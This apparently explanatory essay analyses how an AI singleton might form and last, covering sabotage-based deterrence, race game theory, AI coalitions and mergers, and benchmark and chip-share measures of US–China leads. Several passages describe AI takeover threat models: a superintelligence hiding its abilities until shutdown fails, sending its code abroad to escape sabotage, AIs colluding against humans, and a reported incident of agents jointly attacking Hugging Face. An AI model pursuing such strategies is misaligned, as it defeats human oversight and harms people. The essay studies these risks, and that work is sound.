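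A leader could try to protect its data centres by burying them. Hendrycks and his co-authors estimate that this would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and push the cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars, and rivals could sabotage the site while it was being built. They still want governments to agree not to bury data centres, as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences. They also recommend putting data centres far from cities, making the steps of escalation clear in advance and allowing inspections, so that nobody attacks a data centre that only runs a chatbot.

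The weakest part of the proposal is detection. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, think the stand-off is stable only while rivals can monitor each other's projects and easily disrupt them. Both conditions probably hold today, because training a leading model takes many thousands of advanced chips, but better algorithms could change that. Security would also have to be good enough to keep terrorists from stealing a model but weak enough to let foreign governments sabotage it. That balance is hard to strike, and a developer that improved its security for ordinary reasons would look as if it were preparing to seek dominance.

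Rivals might also react too slowly. Hendrycks and his co-authors themselves suggest that fully automated AI research could fit a decade of progress into a year. If a government needed three months to notice a project, confirm what it had seen and order an attack, the project would have achieved what would previously have taken two and a half years. The attack might also come after the developer had copied the finished model elsewhere.

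Escalation is the other main worry. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China or the United States would risk war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looked harmless, especially while many politicians regard superintelligence as science fiction. They think either might take that risk if an intelligence explosion were plainly under way, so the threat would become believable only when little time was left to carry it out. Two of these colleagues, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, add in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that if projects became resistant to hacking and other sabotage, missile strikes would be the only threat left, which would be dangerously unstable.

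Training runs often go wrong for no obvious reason, which Hendrycks and colleagues count as useful cover for covert sabotage. But this is also a drawback, because if everyone knew that rivals were ready to sabotage, a government whose training run failed by accident would suspect an attack and might retaliate.

A visible project with vulnerable data centres probably would face sabotage, so these objections don't refute the basic idea. But they suggest that MAIM would work best against a slow, public bid for dominance and worst against a fast, secret one, which is also the kind most likely to succeed.

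### Whether a race defeats itself

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the case for racing to superintelligence rests on assumptions that are reasons not to race. People who want the United States to race usually assume that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states act rationally to survive. If so, China would have a strong reason to use force to stop the United States from winning. Katzke and Futerman add that a race would make developers more likely to lose control of their AI, and that the winning government could use the technology against its own democracy.

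They conclude that the contest is a trust dilemma, though many people see it as a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma, which has the structure of Rousseau's stag hunt, each side does best if both hold back, and races only if it expects the other to race. Reassurance is therefore enough to prevent a race in a trust dilemma, while a prisoner's dilemma requires an enforcer. Fearon finds it far-fetched that two states would fail to solve a pure stag hunt, since they could talk. If he is right, a race that continued despite talks would suggest that at least one government preferred to win, or that neither could check what the other was doing.

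Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, calculate when each kind of contest arises. Two states choose between pausing and racing. A state that wins safely gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, so the loser gets nothing if the winner takes all. If the winner has raced, there is a 15 per cent chance that it loses control of its AI, and both states then get −C. Racing also improves a state's chance of winning, most when there is little uncertainty (σ) about what building superintelligence requires. For evenly matched states, their formulas give these results.

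| Setting | Chance that a state wins if it alone races | It pauses if its rival pauses, provided C is at least | It pauses even if its rival races, provided C is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, σ = 0.1 | 82% | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, σ = 0.2 | 68% | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| W = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | 82% | 0.8 | 5.9 |

In the first row, both states race if C is below 1.6, meaning they consider losing control less than 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. Both pause if C is above 8.9. Between those values, they face a trust dilemma, where each does what it expects the other to do. A government that thought losing to its rival was as bad as human extinction would have a C of zero and would race in all three settings.

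When one state is stronger, the weaker one may be the only one that races and so endangers everybody. Suppose σ is 0.1, the winner takes all, and the stronger state would win 88 per cent of the time if both raced or both paused. If C is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the stronger state pauses because it will probably win anyway, and the weaker one races because racing raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 per cent.

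The thresholds depend on a guess about how likely racing is to cause a catastrophe. If the chance were 5 per cent instead of 15, an evenly matched state in the first setting would need a C of 2.9 rather than 1.6 to join a pause. The model also has only two players, who choose once and know how far apart they are. Roussel and colleagues expect more players to make a pause harder.

They see signs that governments are taking loss of control more seriously, such as the safety institute that Britain set up in November 2023 and the American one that followed. Rendall and colleagues point instead to the Trump administration, which has promised global AI dominance and shown little concern about whether superintelligence would follow human wishes. A pause requires both governments to fear catastrophe enough, so growing concern among experts or voters is not sufficient.

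When both states pause in this model, one of them still eventually builds superintelligence, but does so safely. If the winner takes all, the other ends up with nothing. The result shows when self-interest favours caution, but even a cautious race could end anarchy by producing a single ruler.

### An AI at the top

Rendall and his co-authors argue that a state with a decisive lead could replace anarchy with hierarchy, but that a superintelligence that escaped control might become the "hierarch" itself. In that case, no government would gain the dominance it was racing for. Racing makes this outcome more likely because it diverts time and money from safety research and discourages competitors from cooperating on it.

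In this case people are in B's position. They can still shut the AI down, but they expect to lose that power, and the AI cannot credibly promise to treat them well afterwards. The AI has reason to hide its abilities until a shutdown would fail. Both sides might want to strike first even if both would prefer to cooperate. Rendall and colleagues also mention a suggestion by the researcher Lukas Gloor that an AI could send its code and engineering instructions to foreign governments that have little to lose, and promise them world domination. Sabotaging one country's data centres would not then stop the AI.

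One recommendation is to share methods for making AI safe, even with rivals. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because an accidental Soviet launch would have hurt Americans too. Sharing AI safety methods would reduce the danger from a careless winner, but it would not stop a careful one from ruling.

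### A common enforcer

If the commitment problem exists because nobody can enforce promises, several AIs could create an enforcer. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, calls this an AI Leviathan, after the state in Thomas Hobbes's political philosophy. Many AIs would give up some of their power to a collective that protected them and punished any member that exploited the others. Hendrycks bases the idea on the anthropologist Christopher Boehm's account of early human groups, in which people banded together against anyone who tried to dominate them, helped by weapons that let a weak person kill a strong one.

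The arrangement works only as long as no member is stronger than all the others combined. Suppose five AIs have 40, 20, 15, 15 and 10 per cent of the total power. Together, the four smaller ones can restrain the largest with 60 against 40. They can still do so with 50 if the smallest stays out, but not with 35 if one of the 15s stays out as well. Hendrycks notes that wealth and power are often far more concentrated than this, and that an AI with few weaknesses might have nothing to fear from the equivalent of a pistol. He therefore wants people to build the means of cooperation before one system outgrows the rest.

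Whether the Leviathan ends anarchy depends on how permanent it is. AIs that allied against each would-be tyrant and then disbanded would be balancing, as states do. A standing body that could stop any challenger, including one of its own members, would be a singleton even if no single AI ruled it.

Such a body also creates a new commitment problem. Once its members have given it their power, it could break its promises to them, or a majority could use it against the minority. Hendrycks warns that AIs able to cooperate could also collude against humans. He proposes keeping them dependent on people, for example by designing them to function properly only if people are well, but he expects competition to erode such restrictions because AIs would be more efficient without them.

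### Merger

AIs could go further and replace themselves with one successor. In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, Dai (2019) recalls his earlier idea that AIs might coordinate much more easily than people by doing something like merging their utility functions, the rules by which they score outcomes. In a simple version, two AIs jointly build a third that maximises a weighted sum of their scores, then give it everything they own.

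A merger could solve the commitment problem in the example. If A and B merge this year with equal weights, A will no longer exist as a separate party that could grow stronger next year and break the deal. B gives up a war with an expected payoff of 40 a year in exchange for about half of what the successor achieves, and neither side suffers the losses of fighting.

The effect of the weights depends on how the value of extra resources changes as each AI gets more. If each AI's score grows with the logarithm of its resources, so that each extra unit is worth less than the last, the successor divides everything in proportion to the weights. But if every unit is worth as much as the last, a successor with weights of 51 and 49 would spend everything on the first goal, so AIs with such goals would have to agree on the division of resources instead of the weights. Two AIs that each wanted the other's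 goal to fail might find no division that both would accept.

Each party would need to verify several things before it agreed:

- the other's real goals, since an AI could misstate its preferences to get a larger share;
- the other's real strength, which determines what weights are fair;
- the successor's design, which might contain a hidden instruction that favours one side;
- the handover, since a party could keep back resources or a secret copy of itself.

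The last risk is easier to limit than the others. If A and B each hand over a tenth of their resources at a time, a party that stops cooperating can cheat the other out of only one instalment. For the design, Hendrycks and colleagues suggest a tool that might help, an AI inspector that could examine a project on site and report only whether it kept to the agreed limits, without revealing any secrets.

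Reading an AI's goals is much harder. Rendall and colleagues point out that training rewards what a system does but leaves its reasons largely unknown, and that leading models can often tell when they are being tested. So neither today's AIs nor people acting for them could meet the first condition. Later AIs might be able to read other AIs' goals, but by then developers would have solved much of the problem of controlling AI.

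Copies of one model have fewer of these difficulties. *AGIs as collectives* argues that people will copy a capable system many times and let the copies share what they learn. *Your left brain doesn't trade with your right* imagines AIs sharing skills by copying parts of their internal settings, without contracts or trade. A reply to the post doubts this will hold once AIs keep learning on the job, since copies with different experience might no longer fit together so easily. Even AIs that share skills may have different goals.

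Dai describes a route to concentration that doesn't require AIs to merge their goals. Copies of one AI that all served the same person could avoid much of the coordination costs that limit company size, and could profitably take over far more of the economy than any company has today. That person would still be subject to a government, so the result would be a giant firm. It would become a singleton only if it became able to defy every state.

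A merger produces a singleton if it includes every AI and government able to resist, or if the successor can stop those left out. Such a successor is a singleton even if it serves the goals of several parties to the merger. A partial merger is more dangerous. Suppose three AIs have 40, 30 and 30 per cent of the total power. If the two smaller ones merge, the largest would face an opponent with 60 per cent, so it has a strong reason to attack before they finish. It could also offer one of them better terms to merge with it instead, which would leave the third facing an opponent with 70 per cent.

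Governments could try the same thing by building one AI jointly, as the Baruch Plan proposed for atomic energy. They would have to agree on whose instructions it followed and let each other inspect the work, and Rendall and colleagues expect some of the obstacles that defeated atomic control to return. Governments would also want to prevent mergers among the AIs. If an American and a Chinese system agreed to build a common successor, both governments would stand to lose control of their country's most important technology, and each could still cut the power.

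## Measurements of today's leads and forecasts of where they go

Whether rivals attack, bargain or merge depends partly on how far behind they are. Researchers estimate the gaps between AI rivals by comparing models' test scores and tracing where the most advanced chips end up.

### Leads between developers

The broadest running comparison of AI models is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI publishes. OpenAI's GPT-4 held first place for about a year after its release in March 2023. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, and by June 2026 the leader had changed 17 times, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. The median time in first place was about seven weeks, and the longest since GPT-4's was just over three months.

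Companies overtake each other less often than this suggests, because some of the 17 changes were a company beating its own model. The website Globaia counts 12 changes between companies from February 2024 to a record set in November 2026, so a company has kept the lead for a little under three months on average.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set that November record with 174 points, five more than the previous best, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Epoch AI finds that the record has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so five points equal about four months of progress at that pace. Bogaart and her co-authors note that the score is above the trend but is only one data point. The lead may have been brief, since OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra eight days later, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026).

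Different indexes can rank different systems first. In early November, the testing firm Artificial Analysis scored Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 59, Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and GPT-6 Astra at 57, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026). Epoch put the last two in the opposite order, with a 72 per cent chance that Astra was the more capable. Fable 5.2 then took first place on the Artificial Analysis index too, with 65, as PYMNTS reported in *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

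A single score also doesn't show who leads in which field. Astra set a record in mathematics when it came out, but it scored 164 in software engineering, against 167 for Anthropic's older Fable 5.1 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). The software score probably matters more to whether a short lead could grow, because writing and testing code is a large part of AI research.

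Test scores have other weaknesses. Epoch AI acknowledges that companies may report only their best results, and tries to correct for this by running its own tests and using independent ones. It can't fully correct for developers who train their models to do well on particular tests.

### How far behind open models are

Anyone can download and run an open model, whereas customers can use a closed one only through its developer. Most of the best open models are now Chinese, so their lag behind closed models is also a rough guide to the gap between China and the United States. It is rough because Chinese companies also have closed models, such as Alibaba's Qwen4-Max.

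To measure open models' lag, Epoch took the best open model available on each day from January to May 2026 and found the last date on which the leading model at the time was not clearly better. Scores are uncertain, so Epoch recalculated them many times from random samples of the test results. It counted an older leader as matched if the open model beat it in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations. The average lag was four months, compared with three months for the period from 2023 to October 2025.

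This rule favors the follower. If the open model has to score higher outright, the lag is six months. The average gap was eight points, or nearly seven months of progress at 14 points a year.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and judged in May that it was about eight months behind the frontier in five fields combined. The comparison counts only models that the public can use (CAISI 2026). *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from CAISI's British counterpart, AISI, reports that open-weight models lag by four to seven months in hacking, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

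AISI tested models on 70 short tasks, each of which requires a particular skill, such as finding a flaw in a program. It also tested them on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Nobody was defending the network, so success there does not show that a model could break into a well-guarded one.

| Follower | What the test covered | Lag | Tester |
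|---|---|---|---|
| Best open models, January to May 2026 | Many fields combined | 4 months, or 6 under the stricter rule | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five fields combined | About 8 months | CAISI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Short hacking tasks | 5 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Several fields combined | About 6 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Long simulated attack | Just under 7 months | AISI |

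The Chinese company Z.ai described the coding ability of its model GLM-5.2 as close to that of Anthropic's best public models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found it much weaker on a software test that CAISI had written and kept private, so that no developer could have trained on it. The forum post *How far behind are open models* reaches a similar conclusion from other data, that public tests understate how far open models are behind by almost a factor of two. Part of that difference may come from testers who run open models through outside companies that serve them badly.

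AISI warns that its result does not show whether open models will match the large jump in hacking ability that two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. The first evidence suggested that they had not caught up quickly. In July, CAISI (2026) and AISI tested the hacking ability of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It scored 32.2 per cent, against an average of 76.2 per cent for the top American models, according to Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. Kimi K3 ranked third for general ability on the Artificial Analysis index in July but had fallen to ninth by September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

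The smallest published gap between American and Chinese models is also the least informative. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) cites a Stanford report that put the best Chinese model 2.7 per cent behind the best American one in March 2026. The figure comes from Arena, a website where people choose between two answers without knowing which models wrote them. The American model was rated 1,503 and the Chinese one 1,464. The zero point is arbitrary, as it is for chess ratings, so a percentage difference is meaningless. If Arena's ratings work as chess ratings do, a 39-point lead means that people would prefer the American model's answer about 56 per cent of the time. That lead is narrow, but it reflects what people like in everyday answers, which may have little to do with ability at research or war.

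### Leads that public releases hide

All these comparisons depend on what developers let others test. Epoch notes that leading companies sometimes withhold their most capable models for reasons of safety, profit or competition.

CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 gives some idea of how much this can hide, because it includes Mythos Preview, which Anthropic offered only to selected organisations. The table shows percentage scores on four of the assessment's tests.

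| Test | GLM-5.2 (open) | Claude Opus 4.8 (public) | GPT-5.5 (public) | Mythos Preview (restricted) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting programs in another language (private test) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| Building attacks on Chrome's JavaScript engine | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| Hacking puzzles | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| Graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |

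In the first two tests, Mythos Preview was about 19 points ahead of Opus 4.8, a bigger gap than between Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2, so anyone who judged Anthropic by its public models would have badly underestimated it. But OpenAI's public model nearly matched Mythos Preview at rewriting programs and beat it at hacking puzzles, so the restricted model gave Anthropic a clear lead over its main rival only in building attacks. CAISI tested the American models with some safeguards switched off, and the versions sold to the public would refuse some of this work.

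Restricted access has since become common. OpenAI offers GPT-6 Cyber, which found 81 previously unknown serious flaws in the Firefox browser, only to approved security customers. Anthropic lets only organisations it has checked use Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards. Fable 5.2, the public version, is just as intelligent but will do less.

Outsiders know least about models that laboratories have not released, such as the three that METR tested at Anthropic. If the leader holds back each new model for three months while the follower releases its own at once, a lag of four months measured from release dates is really seven. If both wait three months, the measured lag is correct. No published study compares how long different companies wait, so the size of the error is unknown.

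### Who has the computing power

Chips are harder to hide than models. Nearly all advanced AI chips go through packaging plants in Taiwan, so Epoch AI can use customs records to estimate where they go. Its *Geopolitics of AI* puts the American share of AI computing power since 2022 at 72 per cent and the Chinese share at about 10 per cent, including chips that China makes itself. The American share rose to 78 per cent of new capacity in the first half of 2026, according to 何's Taiwanese news report *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (2026). China has about 18 per cent of the chips by number, but many of them are less powerful.

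Epoch finds that the computing capacity the world adds each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. At that rate, a country that receives a seventh as much new capacity as another is a little over two years behind it. Chinese models are probably only four to eight months behind the leading ones, so something other than chips must be helping them.

One explanation for the size of the American lead is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a better one. Heffernan reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that American developers train with about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones. The institute estimates that this would give them a lead of about 13 months, but that distillation cuts it to about six and a half. In September, American security agencies accused Chinese developers of aggressively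 distilling American models. The Chinese embassy called similar accusations against Moonshot entirely unfounded. If the estimate is right, the United States could double its lead by stopping distillation, without any breakthrough.

Epoch's ownership data do not show who uses the chips (Epoch AI), and most leading AI developers rent theirs. Beyond the chips it officially imports or makes, China also gets computing power from smuggled chips and from foreign data centres that Chinese customers rent (Epoch AI). More importantly for the question of a single ruler, the American 72 per cent is divided among several competing companies and their customers. One actor would hold that advantage only if the government took charge of it or one company bought out the rest.

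China's position in chips probably won't improve soon. Heffernan's *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two* reports that Epoch expects chips from Huawei, China's main chip designer, to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030. But China added more than eight times as much electricity generating capacity as the United States in 2025, and a country with plenty of power can make up for weak chips by running more of them, if it can manufacture enough.

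### Several poles, two, or a sudden winner

These figures suggest that several developers are nearly level and that two countries are far ahead of the others. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* calls the AI world "currently bipolar" and counts 40 notable models from the United States in 2024, 15 from China and three from Europe. Middle powers such as India, Japan and the Gulf states hope to make the AI world multipolar by specialising in chips, energy or data centres, but Segal doubts they can catch up if leading models keep getting more expensive.

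The political scientist Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, calls the likely result an asymmetric AI bipolarity. The evidence for an asymmetry is good, since the United States leads in models and computing power, while China leads in electricity, industrial robots and the spread of open models. Each could then use its stronger fields to hurt the other, as China did with rare earths. A lead in one field would be much less likely to become rule over everyone.

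A follower can also do damage while it is months behind. In a test by Epoch, the open Chinese model GLM-5.3 broke into six recent versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. It worked out the flaws from security fixes that Mozilla had published but users had not yet received. The flaws a leader discovers can therefore help its followers attack once fixes are published. Epoch could not repeat the result with Chrome.

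The opposing view is that none of this matters once AI does most AI research. Amadori and colleagues call this the dominance doctrine. In its strict form, any lead, however small, then only widens. They quote an Anthropic investor pitch predicting that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up later. Those models now exist, and the leading companies still overtake one another every few months. The prediction was about the next generations of models, so it could still come true, but there is no sign of it yet.

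If the doctrine were right, the lag in months should start to grow. The present trend is unclear, because Epoch's figure for open models in all fields rose from three months to four, while AISI's for hacking fell. But each month of lag now clearly means a larger gap on the index, which rose by 6 points a year before the first "reasoning" models of late 2024 and has risen by 14 points a year since. A four-month lag is now a gap of nearly five points, up from two.

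### One forecast and its arithmetic

Forecasts of which outcome will follow are opinions, even when they include numbers. The forum post *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* is useful because it shows the calculation. In its unipolar outcome, one nation gains a decisive strategic advantage and uses it to control the future. In its multipolar outcome, no nation has such an advantage until at least the end of the century. In its catastrophe outcome, humanity is destroyed or loses control, most likely to AI.

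| What the leading project attempts | Chance of the attempt | Chance of avoiding catastrophe | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unipolar outcome | 2/3 | 1/4 | 1/6, about 17% |
| Multipolar outcome | 1/3 | 3/4 | 1/4, or 25% |

The remaining 58 per cent is the chance of catastrophe. Attempts at dominance, which the author thinks encourage haste and careless safety work, account for 50 of those points. The four inputs are guesses, and the results depend heavily on them. If the leading project were as likely to seek a multipolar outcome as the author thinks it is to seek dominance, the chances would be about 8 per cent for a unipolar outcome, 50 for a multipolar one and 42 for catastrophe.

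The table also has no category for a failed attempt at dominance. In one of the author's own stories, other nuclear powers discover a secret project and force it to become an international one. That bid for dominance ends in a multipolar outcome, so by the author's reasoning the 25 per cent is probably too low. One commenter objected that the post assumes advanced AI would give a country a decisive advantage before the AI became a danger to everyone. The author replied that an AI takeover was the most likely outcome.

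The author's categories do not separate worlds ruled by one AI or coalition from worlds where several compete. "Multipolar" includes a world in which the nuclear powers build one superintelligence together, in one place, to serve all their governments. This could be a singleton in Bostrom's sense. So could another multipolar scenario, in which AIs enforce a treaty that prevents any nation from overpowering the rest. "Catastrophe" includes both worlds where one AI rules and worlds where several AIs compete after people have lost control. The author's numbers therefore imply at least a 17 per cent chance of a singleton, if the dominant nation keeps its position, but they set no useful upper limit.

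## Arguments about what could end an AI singleton

Forecasts of this kind do not cover how long a singleton would last once it formed. Almost every government in history has fallen, which gives some reason to doubt that one would endure. By definition, no rival could overthrow a singleton, so its end would have to come from within, from nature, or from somewhere beyond its reach.

Bostrom briefly suggested in 2005 that a singleton might be "perpetually stable" if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies let it prevent internal challenges. The writer Holden Karnofsky has argued that AI could produce societies that stay stable for billions of years, but in Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”* he names that claim as one of the weakest parts of his case. In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in detail that artificial general intelligence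 (AGI), roughly AI that can do any mental work a person can, would make such stability technically feasible. They mostly leave aside how likely or desirable it is.

### The order and its goals

According to *What is lock-in?*, the physicist Riedel considers values locked in if there is an AGI singleton and its values do not change. Either condition can fail without the other. A singleton could survive while its values change, for example if a world republic voted for new aims every few years or a world dictator changed his mind. A singleton could also break up into several governments that all kept its constitution, much as China's form of rule outlived the Qin dynasty.

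Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) treats the survival of values as far more important than the survival of a particular regime, because values determine how good the future is. Whether anarchy returns depends more on whether the regime survives, because two governments with the same constitution can still quarrel over a border with no higher authority to settle it.

A singleton might also change its goals on purpose. Finnveden and his co-authors think almost no humans would create an extremely stable institution whose goal they could not later change. MacAskill warned in a 2026 interview with Wiblin that locking in today's best guesses could permanently entrench errors that nobody can see yet. These are reasons to expect a singleton's goals to change, but not to expect its rule to end, because those who keep their goals open may still be determined to stay in charge.

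### How human rule ends

| What ends human rule | How an AI singleton might avoid it | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Death and succession | Move to new hardware, or hand over to an exact copy | The copy changes as it learns |
| Disloyal officials and soldiers | Fill the posts with AIs built to obey, and monitor them | The monitors become disloyal |
| Lost or distorted information | Store the founding goals in many places | All copies share the same mistake |
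| Economic decline | Plan better, with no competitor to exploit its errors | It still needs electricity and spare parts |
| Outside conquest | Leave no outsider strong enough | Space colonies or aliens |

Forethought describes how a dominant government could make a constitution permanent. The government would train an AI to understand the constitution and to have the goal of enforcing it, and would keep copies of that AI in several places. Every military and police robot would obey the constitution, bring disputes to the AI, and watch for anyone building armed machines with other loyalties. As the enforcing AIs learned and changed, the government would reload the original to check them, which Forethought compares to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what they had meant by the American constitution.

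Rulers might not need much enforcement if they could choose the preferences of new AIs, and eventually of new people. Forethought expects that the subjects of such a dictatorship would sincerely support it, which would make surveillance unnecessary. This holds only if the subjects actually have the preferences the rulers chose. If rulers wrongly believed they had succeeded and ended surveillance, they would lose a way to discover the mistake.

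New technology has often upset old regimes, and it is more dangerous to a singleton than economic decline, which matters less when there are no competitors. Forethought argues that the danger from new technology would fade as a civilisation approached technological maturity, the point at which it has made essentially every discovery it ever will. But a singleton would probably form during an intelligence explosion, when inventions arrive fastest, so its early years would be the most dangerous.

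### From ten years to a very long time

A new singleton could secure its future in stages. Forethought imagines a world government whose leaders are fairly sure of keeping power for ten years. They use those years to secure the next 20, then use those 20 to secure the next 40, and so on. Forethought calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

Whether an AI singleton could rule forever depends on how quickly its risk of losing power falls. Suppose the chance of losing power is 10 per cent in the first ten years, 5 per cent in the next 20, 2.5 per cent in the next 40, and halves again in every later period. The chance of never losing power is then about 81 per cent. If the risk is instead 10 per cent in every period, the chance of survival drops below half after seven periods, or 1,270 years, and keeps falling towards zero, even though the average yearly risk halves from one period to the next.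 To have a chance of ruling forever, the singleton therefore has to reduce its yearly risk faster than the periods lengthen.

The historical cases in the essay, such as the crusade that destroyed the Cathars in southern France and Stalin's purges of his own party, show that rulers often try to entrench themselves, but they don't show the risk shrinking in this way. Stalin's party, for example, lost power in 1991.

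### Storing a goal for a billion years

Computer memory makes errors, for instance when a cosmic ray flips a bit from 0 to 1. A commenter named Trammell asked Finnveden and colleagues how much extra storage it would take to keep a petabyte (a million gigabytes) intact for a billion years. Finnveden took an error rate for ordinary memory from a programmers' forum, which gives each bit about a 15 in a trillion chance of flipping each day. He then supposed that the computer stores several copies of every bit and once a day resets all the copies of each bit to the value most of them hold.

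| Times each bit is stored | Result for a petabyte after a billion years |
|---|---|
| 1 | Over 99 per cent of bits have flipped at least once |
| 3 | About two million errors |
| 5 | 99.99 per cent chance of no errors at all |

Protecting data against fires, earthquakes and careless deletion requires keeping copies in different places. If each of five sites had a 0.1 per cent chance of losing its copy on any day, and the others replaced it within a day, the chance that at least one copy always survived would be about 99.96 per cent. The scheme takes 25 times the original storage.

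The calculation assumes that the sites fail independently. If events that destroyed every copy, such as a war or a fault in the software that all five sites ran, happened once in a billion years on average, the chance of survival would drop to about 37 per cent. The calculation therefore settles the problem of random damage, which is the easiest part, but leaves out anything that destroys all the copies at once. It also assumes a working civilisation that supplies electricity and replaces old hardware.

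Trammell worried that a civilisation that used 24 of every 25 units of storage for spare copies might lose out to less careful competitors. Finnveden replied that only a few key files would need this protection, such as the minds of the main decision-makers. He also suspected that random errors might act more like cancer, splitting an institution into quarrelling factions, than like a slow corruption of values. If so, even a singleton that did not care whether its goals drifted would want to prevent errors, because they would threaten its rule.

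### Copies that learn

An AI's goals would be much easier to preserve if they sat in a separate file that learning never changed. But human values seem to consist of many habits and intuitions spread through the whole mind, and experience alters them. Finnveden and colleagues consider that AI goals may be similar, and they wrote mostly with this harder case in mind.

The singleton could limit drift by restarting an AI from the stored original. An AI restarted every year could drift for at most a year, but it would lose whatever it had learned except what it could read in its own notes. Asking the original to judge its changed copies avoids that loss. But after a few thousand years the original might not understand the cases, just as Madison would need a lot explained to him before he could rule on a dispute about AI.

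In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, an Overcoming Bias review of MacAskill's 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, Robin Hanson makes the broader objection that immortality does not bring stable values. Firms, cities and nations can last indefinitely, yet their values often change a great deal. Software doesn't age either, but it "consistently rots". This is a good objection to inferring stability from immortality alone. It is weaker against specific remedies such as restoring a singleton's founders and consulting them, which no firm or nation has been able to do. Software also rots largely because the systems around it change, and a singleton could slow those changes.

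A singleton might eventually want a successor more capable than any copy of itself. It would then face the problem human developers face now, of making a smarter system want what its makers want. A singleton that had escaped its developers' control would exist because they had failed at this, and it might not know how to do better.

The commenter Michael Plant saw a tension between the case for lock-in, which assumes that somebody can align an AI with chosen goals and turn it off and on again, and the expectation of many people who fear AI that both will fail. Finnveden answered that enough time and effort would probably solve alignment. He quoted Yudkowsky, who thinks people could solve it with a hundred years and unlimited retries but have to get it right on the first critical attempt. A singleton would have a better chance, because no competitor would hurry it and it could test successors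 for centuries on isolated computers. The danger would be greatest if it replaced itself during the rapid progress that brought it to power.

### Whether copies of one model act as one

Forethought argues that if Stalin had been able to train an AI that closely imitated him, copies of it could have filled every position in the Politburo, the police and the army, and his regime might have lasted indefinitely without outside interference.

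Stalin is an odd example because he spent his career removing people who might replace him, and no copy of him would be willing to take orders. Copies that each want to rule have the same reason to distrust one another as Bostrom's conspirators do. Even copies that all want the same constitution enforced may come to disagree about how to enforce it, because they do different jobs, such as running power stations or commanding troops, and so see different things.

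Monitoring does not solve this problem, because a ruler with automated enforcement has to trust the systems that watch its soldiers, just as human rulers have to trust the soldiers themselves. If the monitors and the armed robots combined, they could replace the ruler. This might start a civil war between parts of the singleton and so bring back anarchy, or it might just replace the old singleton with a new one that has different goals.

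AI agents have already acted together without permission. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined a July 2026 incident in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents were in contact and about 700 joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. They also report that one agent decided to stay out and described what another was doing as malicious.

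A large group of agents formed against its operator's wishes, and not all of the agents joined. A ruler made of many agents would have reason to worry about both facts. The evidence is limited, though, because the agents had no territory to rule, they were not necessarily identical copies, and some of those that stayed out may never have had to choose.

### Errors that every copy shares

Keeping the copies identical would reduce the danger of division, but it would expose them all to the same mistakes. In a reply to Finnveden and colleagues, Wei Dai imagined a civilisation that has locked in the goal of creating as much pleasure as possible and fills space with matter arranged to feel pleasure. One of its AIs finds a convincing argument that a new arrangement would produce twice as much pleasure with the same resources. The argument is wrong, but it exploits a flaw in reasoning that all the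 AIs share, so they all accept it. They replace the old design with one that produces something other than pleasure, and the civilisation stops pursuing its goal even though nobody has changed the stored version.

Voting cannot catch an error that all the voters share. If five reviewers were each wrong in 10 per cent of cases, independently of one another, a majority would be wrong in fewer than 1 per cent. If all five were copies with the same flaw, they would be wrong together in 10 per cent. An enemy inside the singleton could exploit this, since a trick that deceived one copy would deceive the rest.

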